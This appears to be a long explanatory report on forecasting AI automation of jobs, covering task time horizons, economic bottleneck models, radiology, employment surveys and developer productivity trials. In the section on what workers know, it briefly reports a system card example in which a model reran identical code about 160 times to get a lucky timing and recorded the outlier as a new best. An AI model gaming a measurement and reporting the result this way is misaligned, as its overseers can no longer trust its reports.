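The METR research note that criticised the AI Futures Model proposes a simpler one. Its author, Thomas Kwa, who also led the original work on time horizons, reduced the 33 parameters to eight and left out the time horizon altogether. The central quantity is f, the fraction of AI R&D tasks that AI has automated:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, and v sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation. People do only the remaining tasks, and these limit the pace, so human labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. That is a factor of 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. The extra productivity makes S grow faster, which raises f.

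A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year because software efficiency was growing fivefold and computing power 2.6-fold. If v is in the middle of his range, raising f from its midpoint of 37.5% to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that takes between five and six years, until the second half of 2031. In the full simulation, computing power grows more slowly after 2029, improvements become harder to find, and automation speeds up research. Its median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032.

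The date is most sensitive to v and to how quickly improvements become harder to find. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the work. He could not test the model on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. He still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

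Kwa forecasts 99% automation, which is also a different event from the one Lifland and colleagues forecast. In Kwa's model, no task can substitute for another, so research would stop completely if people stopped working at that point. That level of automation would therefore fail Cotra's dismissal test, although Kwa treats his date as a rough forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

Evidence published since February does not fit the model well. For automation alone to speed up progress 1.7 times, AI would need to have automated at least 78% of the tasks, even with the inputs most favourable to labour. But Anthropic's index found no work at the fully autonomous level. Either the 1.7 figure is too high, or AI speeds up research a good deal by assisting people, which the model does not allow for.

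### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

METR's tasks are mostly software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of trend across the whole economy. They wrote 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 O∗NET tasks, had 41 language models attempt them, and collected more than 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. A response succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

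The models succeeded 60% of the time. Half of the responses were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial amount of text.

Task length mattered far less in Mertens and colleagues' study than in METR's tests. When tasks were ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about seven percentage points, from 60% to 53%. The same increase in length would lower the rate from 50% to 9% on the curve implied by Claude Mythos Preview's two horizons. Mertens and colleagues compare the steep curve to crashing waves, because a small improvement in AI suddenly brings a range of longer tasks within reach. They call their result a rising tide, in which AI improves gradually at tasks of all lengths.

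The doubling time is misleading on its own. In the O∗NET study, the length of task that models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's latest results. Yet the success rate on any given task rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, because doubling a task's length hardly makes it harder. AI would take about 14 months to go from 20% to 80% success on a task on METR's curve, and more than seven years on the O∗NET study's flatter curve.

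Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will succeed at 88% to 97% of the tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power or improvements in algorithms may slow. The failure rate was about 30% in late 2025 and halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so at that pace it would not fall to 1% until the second half of the 2030s.

The projected 88% to 97% applies to tasks GPT-4 selected as ones where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, not to all work. The raters also judged written responses to a self-contained request. Some of the flatness may be an artefact, since random errors in the ratings or in the estimated task lengths would make length seem less important than it is. The study is still a better guide than METR's software tasks for someone whose work consists of many short written products, but it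 is less useful for a researcher whose projects last months.

### Applying the trend to real research

METR and its critics agree that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR itself had identified: a program scores the results, there is nobody to negotiate or compete with, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes are seldom penalized. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it.

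Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research to estimate AI's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

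Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR counts as 40 hours might take an experienced employee half a day. The right input to the formula is the time a capable newcomer would need, and experienced workers who enter their own time will get a date that is too early.

The trend at OpenAI looks stronger at a 50% success rate. OpenAI reports success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, and we can fit a logistic curve to the two. The curve crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so the task length doubles about every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points for each month and extends the curve to shorter tasks, and because researchers may have changed what they delegate.

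These choices can move a date by years. On METR's trend, AI would succeed at 80% of 160-hour tasks around February 2028. If the trend starts from Naam's 16 minutes instead, the date moves to August 2029 with the same doubling time, and to September 2030 with a doubling time of five months.

Some research work may not follow the trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

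METR replies that time horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates from different starting points. If the same is true of research judgement, AI will improve at it at a similar rate but master it later. This remains an assumption, because nobody has yet measured a time horizon for choosing research directions.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that for tasks AI can't yet do, forecasters should ask how hard the task is in itself rather than extrapolate. They can use the human brain as proof that a solution exists. A 2016 list of AI's abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng did not include answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images, so anyone who had extrapolated from it would have missed most of what AI could do by 2025.

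Erdil estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. It learns from one lifetime of experience, using an algorithm that has to fit in a genome of under 100 megabytes. AI companies can already match the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but not the algorithm. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find that algorithm, a limit he derives from thermodynamics.

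He assumes that companies have used up to 10³⁰ operations so far, and that the total needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in each of the 15 tenfold steps from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵. He expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 steps and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the real probability should be significantly higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

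This method also depends on a guess, because 10⁴⁵ is an upper limit on what evolution could have used, not an estimate of what the search requires. If 10³⁶ operations were certain to be enough, the same growth would cover three of six steps, and the chance would be 50% before any discount.

Erdil's approach is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks. He expects AI to do best where it has more data than people and where evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement but very little time to improve scientific reasoning. He therefore expects science to be more exposed to automation than Eloundou and colleagues did, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 support that view.

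Erdil concedes that extrapolation often predicts the rate of progress better for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. Forecasters can therefore use both methods on the same job. For example, they can extrapolate from AI's record at monitoring training runs, but there is no such record for high-level planning, which researchers hardly delegate.

### Forecasting without a trend

Ho had no trend to extend for the task of writing articles, so he used what he called "vibes-based forecasting". His reasons were sensible, but another person could weigh them differently and reach a date several years from his.

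A forecaster who has no trend for a task can borrow one from related work and estimate how far behind the task is. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks the horizon for writing is 10 to 1,000 times shorter than for programming would add 3.3 to 10 doublings, or 12 to 36 months at the current rate. This is still a guess, but it gives a range, and others can dispute its parts separately.

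The forecaster can also start a record. If Ho repeated his article test each time a new model came out and counted the errors left in the final draft, he would have the beginnings of a trend within a year. He would also learn more from the count than from a pass or fail result. He gave AI a 5% chance of passing by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about the end of 2028, so a failure in December 2026 would lower the 50% only to 47%. If the count had fallen from thirty errors to three, however, he would have good reason to predict an earlier date.

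## From tasks to the whole job, and from ability to replacement

Extrapolation gives a forecaster a date for each task. The job's date depends on whichever required task becomes automatable last, so it is usually later than the median date for a typical task. The gap is smaller if the tasks tend to become automatable together.

### Combining the dates of ten tasks

Suppose a job has ten tasks, and a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do each one by 2029. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI can do all ten by then is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If AI will be able to do either all ten or none, the chance is 50%.

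A simple model gives a case in between. Suppose AI can do a task once its general ability exceeds the task's difficulty, and the forecaster is as unsure about AI's ability in 2029 as about the difficulty of each of the ten tasks. AI can do all ten only if its ability is the highest of these eleven equally uncertain numbers, which has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%.

The table also shows how much later the median date for the job is than the median for its tasks, assuming that the date for each task follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years.

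| How the ten tasks are related | Chance that AI can do all ten by 2029 | Delay of the job's median date |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | About 6 years |
| Half of the uncertainty is shared | 9% | A little over 4 years |
| They stand or fall together | 50% | None |

The middle row fits AI progress best. AI companies use the same general models for many kinds of work, so a better model is usually better at many tasks at once. METR's time horizons also grow at similar rates in different fields, but from very different starting points.

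When AI progresses faster than expected, a forecaster should therefore move all the task dates earlier and narrow the gaps between them, but not eliminate the gaps. At METR's latest pace, for example, the lag between software tasks and work that AI does by looking at a screen would shrink from 32 to 40 months to 19 to 24 months.

The chance that AI can do a whole job by some date can't be higher than the chance that it can do the least likely task by then, however the tasks are related. Anson Ho gave AI a 50% chance of writing his article, one of his three test tasks, by about the end of 2028, so he can't consistently give it more than a 50% chance of doing all three by then.

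### How much faster a partly automated job goes

Long before AI can do a whole job, it can make the person who does it more productive. If AI takes over tasks that filled a share f of the working time, and the person spends all the freed time on the remaining tasks, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, and Thomas Kwa's model of AI research uses it. Automating 90% of the working time makes the work ten times as fast. A faster AI would not speed it up further, because the remaining 10% is the bottleneck.

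The formula leaves out the time people spend checking what AI has done. If checking takes a fraction c of the time that the automated tasks used to take, the factor becomes

1 / (1 − f + c × f)

| Share of working time automated | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up if checking takes a fifth of the old time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |

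If checking the AI's work takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, the speed-up can never exceed fivefold. If checking takes longer than doing the task, AI slows the work down. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for medical AI at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting abnormalities in scans can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real.

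The share f also has to be a share of time, but a success rate is a share of cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance work in organisations, warns that success on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If AI handles 90% of the cases, but the other 10% took 40% of the staff's time, the work goes 2.5 times as fast rather than 10 times.

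Checking can also take less effort when AI does several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist checks only the report. In the paper's model, checking the report takes the same effort whether AI did one of those steps or all three.

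But a longer chain is more likely to contain a mistake. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three will succeed only 51% of the time, compared with 86% if each succeeds 95% of the time. Better AI may therefore change little until it is reliable enough for a longer chain and the employer hands over several steps at once. An employer may even give AI a step that a person does better, because stopping for that person would mean another check.

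Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for this in records of how people use Claude. The steps that people give to AI are next to each other more often than by chance. People are also more likely to give the same kind of step to AI when AI does the neighbouring steps in the workflow. O∗NET does not list tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model order them, but they found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented. Employers may therefore automate neighbouring tasks together even when AI is not equally good at them.

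### Weak links and O-rings

Economists describe bottlenecks with two closely related concepts, weak links and the elasticity of substitution. A weak link is a task that limits total output however well everything else goes. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the US economy from such tasks. The model depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

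Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy and that σ is 0.3. Then infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Output would rise by half if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

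For a share of 90% and σ of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a factor of 2.7, far below the tenfold speed-up above. The factor is lower because they leave resources in the rest of the economy where they were, while the speed-up formula assumes that workers move all their freed time to the bottleneck. One person can often do that within a day, but an economy can't quickly turn accountants into electricians, so a forecaster should not apply the speed-up formula to a country.

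In the O-ring model, a poor result on one task reduces the value of the others. Output is the product of the quality of all the tasks, so halving the quality of one task halves output. The economist Michael Kremer named the model in 1993 after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI and adds that a worker who hands some tasks to AI has more time to do the others well.

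In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas considers a worker who divides the day equally between ten tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the ten qualities. If AI takes over five tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other five, which doubles their quality. This multiplies output by 2⁵, or 32, if AI does its five tasks as well as the worker did. Output still rises as long as AI does them more than half as well.

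The factor of 32 is unrealistic, because spending twice as long on an email doesn't make it twice as good. The direction of the effect is more plausible, because a researcher who no longer has to format tables can think harder about the experiment and may become more valuable to the employer. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that wages can rise while a job is partly automated, and that exposure scores, which average over tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

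A worker's rising value may also give no warning that the job is about to be automated. Imas points out that an employer has much more reason to automate the last task in a job than one of the first. Suppose a company employs 100 people at $100,000 a year each, and automating any one of their 20 equally long tasks costs $10 million. If the other 19 tasks still need people, automating one saves at most 5% of the wage bill, or $500,000 a year, and takes at least 20 years to pay for itself. If only one task is left, automating it saves the entire $10 million wage bill and pays for itself in the first year. A reader of Imas's article concluded that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

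### When the bottleneck moves

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that automating the tasks a person does today may just move the bottleneck to something new. His example is Epoch's podcast, which staff have mostly prepared for by thinking up questions in advance. If Claude became better at this, the staff would still have to understand the questions and ask good follow-ups during the conversation, with a sense of what listeners might be curious about. Interviewing, rather than preparing questions, would then limit the podcast's quality.

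Ho tentatively thinks bottlenecks can move "surprisingly far". His main reason is that AI's strengths and weaknesses are so uneven that people can't easily predict what it will fail at. They often discover a bottleneck only when they run into it.

Workers can't stay ahead of automation for long by moving to bigger projects if the new tasks are simply longer versions of the old ones. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its latest pace, it would reach 80,000 hours, the length of a 40-year career, in early 2030.

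Ho's podcast example involves a different kind of task, because a follow-up question takes seconds and the hard part is judging what a listener wants to know. Research has similar bottlenecks. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Nobody has measured a trend for such decisions, so the horizon calculation gives no date for automating them.

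Once AI can do a new task as soon as someone thinks of it, there will be no new tasks that only people are able to do. Until then, people have an advantage at new work while AI companies collect data and improve their models. How long that advantage lasts matters more than how many new tasks appear. If AI needs five years to learn each new task, even a few could sustain a career, but if it needs a month, workers would have to change tasks constantly and employers might not bother to train them.

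Economic models differ on whether human tasks ever run out. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities: machines eventually do everything, a few per cent of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When they assume that AI continues past patterns of automation, the three cases produce almost identical economic growth for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from past growth which case we are in. They also had to rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call heroic.

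In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that the last stages of automation are slow even when machines eventually take over every task. In their model, the human share of tasks falls as a power law in time. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time and stands at 10% after ten years, it will still be 5% after 20 years and 1% after 100. But the model assumes that machines improve as they accumulate data, and the result might not hold if AI could learn new work from very few examples.

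These models concern all human work, while Ho's question is about one person's job. An economy can still have many human tasks after a particular job has ended, because the new tasks may suit somebody else. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, imagines a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital could combine the remaining work with oversight of the AI in one broad job, or give consultations to a senior doctor and oversight to a technical specialist. Some radiologists who would keep their jobs in the first case would lose them in the second, although AI could do the same things in both.

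People might also keep work that AI could do because the computing power is more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes a Yale economist's argument that AI will go first to the tasks that matter most for economic growth, leaving people with less important ones. People would then still have work, but not their old jobs. Ho's argument is therefore a good reason to add several years to a forecast based on today's tasks, but it doesn't show that there will always be new tasks for people in a given occupation.

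### Radiologists since 2016

Even when AI can do a job, employers may not use it. Radiology is the most familiar example because of a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton clarified in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis.

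The ten years are now over, and Hinton was at least partly right about image analysis. Knowable Magazine describes AI as matching or exceeding doctors' performance. Yet the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% over the same decade. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 open positions in May 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects radiology employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

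One reason is that radiologists do more than read scans. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. By the speed-up formula, AI that read every scan perfectly would make these radiologists about 1.6 times as productive. The speed-up may be larger today, since one of Mousa's readers points out that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans.

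AI was also less reliable in hospitals than in tests. One model flagged surgical staples as bleeding. Most radiology models detect a single finding in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Mousa attributes part of the problem to training data that exclude blurred or ambiguous images.

Widespread use of AI for a task is poor evidence that AI does it well, because employers can adopt software before it is useful. This happened with software that helps doctors read mammograms. From 2001 until 2018, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, paid doctors extra for using it. By 2010, doctors used it for about 74% of mammograms, but a study of 43 clinics found that those with the software carried out 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

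Payment rules and liability are separate obstacles that better AI would not automatically remove. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. IDx-DR, a system that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, can operate without a doctor partly because its maker accepts liability when clinics follow the instructions. For most other systems, a hospital would have to bear the risk itself.

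Some employers would like to replace radiologists if the rules allowed it. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) quotes the head of New York City's public hospital system, the largest in the US, who said the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" and save a lot of money. This is one executive's opinion, but it suggests that the law now protects some of the jobs. If so, employment could fall suddenly after a change in the law, without any new advance in AI.

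Research at AI companies has much less protection. No law requires a licensed researcher to approve an experiment, and the companies are the first to use their own models. They also want faster research badly enough to pay for a lot of computing. The ten years since Hinton's forecast are therefore a poor estimate of how long AI companies would wait to automate research once they could.

### Costs and demand

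An employer saves money only if the total cost of AI, including installing it, checking it and repairing its mistakes, is less than the cost of the worker. High costs can delay automation even when AI does good work.

Whether workers then lose their jobs depends on how many more products customers buy. If each worker becomes G times as productive, and the price falls in the same proportion, employment changes by a factor of

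G^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If productivity doubles and ε is 0.5, sales rise by 41% and employment falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, sales almost triple and employment rises by 41%. An elasticity of 1 leaves employment unchanged. The formula stops applying when AI does the whole job, because extra sales then create no work for people.

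Demand for radiology has been strong. Mousa reports that when Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Use of medical imaging in the US rose by 60% per insured patient from 2000 to 2008, while hospitals there made the same change, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Radiologists' caseloads grew by another 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Cheaper scans explain only part of this growth, since the population was also ageing and more people had health insurance.

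Employment and pay can move in opposite directions, depending on which tasks disappear. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two office occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%.

The outcomes differed because the remaining work required different levels of expertise. Accounting clerks were left with harder problems, which fewer people could solve, while inventory clerks' work became easier, so more people could do it. A forecaster who knew only that computers could do both groups' routine tasks could not have told which occupation would shrink.

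### Forecasts of employment

Some forecasters skip the question of ability and predict employment directly. The forecasting platform Metaculus collects such predictions for the US in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Anyone can take part, and five professional forecasters with good records explain their reasoning. In October 2026, the median forecasts were that, compared with 2025, total employment would be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035.

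Metaculus compares these numbers with BLS projections of about 3% growth over the decade, which it treats as a forecast with little or no effect from AI. The difference by 2035 is about seven percentage points. This is only a rough estimate of AI's effect, because the questions cover changes in employment from any cause, including a recession.

The total combines occupations with very different forecasts. When Metaculus launched the hub, forecasters expected employment to fall by 17.2% by 2035 in the most vulnerable group and to grow by 4.6% in the least vulnerable. They expected especially large losses among software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives. But Metaculus formed the two groups from the occupations with the lowest and highest forecasts, so the gap between them isn't independent evidence that exposure to AI predicts job losses.

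The forecasters' reasons draw on the same ideas as the economic models. One forecaster expects the O-ring effect to save many jobs in 2030, because some part of the work will still need a person, but expects AI to have overcome this limit by 2035. Another, Patrick Molgaard, expects slow adoption even after AI can do the work. He notes that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had already made the job more or less obsolete.

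*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates AI ability from employment more carefully. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability by 2030, then predicted the state of the economy, both overall and assuming each level was reached.

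In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. For example, it outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, as cheaply and reliably as people work today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The next table shows each group's forecast for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The study groups company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

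| Group | 2030, overall forecast | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| AI experts | 61% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 62% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| General public | 62% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

In a rapid scenario where AI surpasses people at most tasks in 2030, the median economist still expects more than half of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs, and most of the rest to an ageing population. The economists' estimates for this scenario were very uncertain, and their combined forecasts give about a one in seven chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050.

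These figures are not directly comparable with Metaculus's. A worker who loses a job and looks for another leaves employment but stays in the labour force, so AI could cause high unemployment with little change in participation.

The economists expected white-collar jobs to grow from 20.4% of the labour force in 2025 to 22% in 2050. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share to stay at about 20%, while superforecasters expected it to fall to 16% and AI experts to 18%. AI in this scenario can already replace all clerical workers, so the economists' forecast seems plausible only if adoption is very slow or people keep finding new office work.

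Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the disagreement about jobs unresolved. The survey may also have underestimated those abilities. In its "slow" scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, METR had found that AI could do about half of its week-long software tasks, though the survey's scenarios also cover robots and creative work.

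### Hiring so far

Early evidence suggests that young workers are having more trouble getting hired, but AI's role is unclear. Karger and colleagues review the main studies up to early 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that, after generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to it fell by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers in those occupations saw little effect. We would expect this pattern if companies kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners.

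Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were taking over beginners' work, the decline should be larger at companies that use it more. The Danish result makes other explanations more likely, such as weaker demand for the companies' products, though employers might also be hiring fewer people because they expect to use AI later.

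A 2026 study by Davis found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the US economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Falling demand for workers would normally push wages down, but average wages could hold up if the people who lost out were mainly low-paid beginners, because experienced workers would then make up a larger share of the average. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale found little change in the overall mix of occupations.

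Company announcements are weaker evidence than any of these studies. Firms such as Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, but an employer may prefer that explanation to admitting that it hired too many. One of the Metaculus forecasters doubts that AI directly caused most of the job losses attributed to it so far. To find out, researchers would need to track companies over time and compare the tasks each company gave to AI with the positions it stopped filling.

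## Predicting the end of one's own job

People who forecast the automation of their own jobs know the work better than outsiders do. But they also have a stake in the answer, and most have no special knowledge of AI. Either can make their forecasts too early or too late.

### What the worker knows

Much of what a job requires is never written down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR experiment with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers reported that AI failed to use important but unwritten knowledge about the projects. AI also slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

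Workers also know what standard their work actually has to meet. METR had early evidence that AI agents working alone could often get the core of a change right on several of these projects. But the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. An outsider who checked only whether the program ran might have accepted work that the project's own reviewers would have sent back.

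Someone who works with AI every day also sees how it reached a result. Anthropic gives examples in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. After one employee asked the model to make a program faster, it ran about 160 extra experiments. Most of them reran identical code to try to get a lucky timing, and the model recorded one such outlier as a new best. Another employee caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, some of them after asking it to check its facts.

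The developers in METR's trial predicted fairly well how long their tasks would take. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. But they were wrong about whether AI would make them faster or slower, which suggests that their experience helped them judge the work itself much more than AI's effect on it.

### Expecting other jobs to go first

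In a national US survey from 2015, most people expected machines to do much of people's work, but most workers thought their own jobs would last. Smith (2016), in the Pew Research Center report *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*, reports that 65% of the 2,001 adults surveyed thought robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work currently done by humans within 50 years. Of the 1,100 who had jobs, 80% thought their own job would definitely or probably exist "in its current form" in 50 years.

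Roughly 60% of workers expected widespread automation and 80% expected their own job to survive, so at least 40% must have expected both (60 + 80 − 100).

The two beliefs could both be true, since machines could do much of the work while most occupations continue with fewer people. But few jobs keep their current form for 50 years even without AI, so 80% looks too high.

Workers may know more about the difficulties of their own jobs than of other people's. An accountant, for example, knows how often clients bring incomplete records but may think a translator just replaces words. If so, workers' forecasts for their own jobs could be more accurate, and their general forecast could be too early. We can't determine from Pew's results which forecast is wrong.

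Workers' sense of who was at risk also reflected the machines of the time. In a 2015 Pew survey, 17% of people in manual jobs were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job to machines or computer programs, compared with 5% of other workers. Today's language models mainly do non-manual work. Pew asked about people's current jobs, so the non-manual workers who were unconcerned may have been right not to expect a change within a few years, but the survey responses did not predict what came later.

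The gap between general and personal expectations persisted after ChatGPT's release. In 2024 Pew surveys, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 32% of workers expected it to reduce their own job opportunities in the long run. The two questions were also worded differently and went to different samples. In large expert surveys, AI researchers also tend to predict a late date for the automation of their own occupation.

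Some people publish early dates for the automation of their own jobs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, for example, expects AI to do large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029 and to end his job a few years later. But people like Ho follow AI closely, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what workers in general believe.

### Feeling faster than one is

Workers often judge how close AI is to doing their job by how much it already helps them. METR's trial tested that impression among software developers. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

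| Source of the estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 48. Screen recordings show that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for AI, waiting for it, checking its work and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which may be why it seemed faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence for this.

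The slowdown may not apply elsewhere, because the models are now old and the developers were experts on large, mature projects where AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues think AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured results is harder to dismiss, because they were wrong about tasks they had just completed, though it was found in only 16 people.

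METR began a larger trial with newer AI tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR 2026). The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial, and AI reduced their working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 among the AI Futures Model's inputs comes from these results.

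METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

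The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the real time saving is probably larger. METR also believes this because of conversations with the participants, but its earlier trial had shown that kind of evidence to be unreliable.

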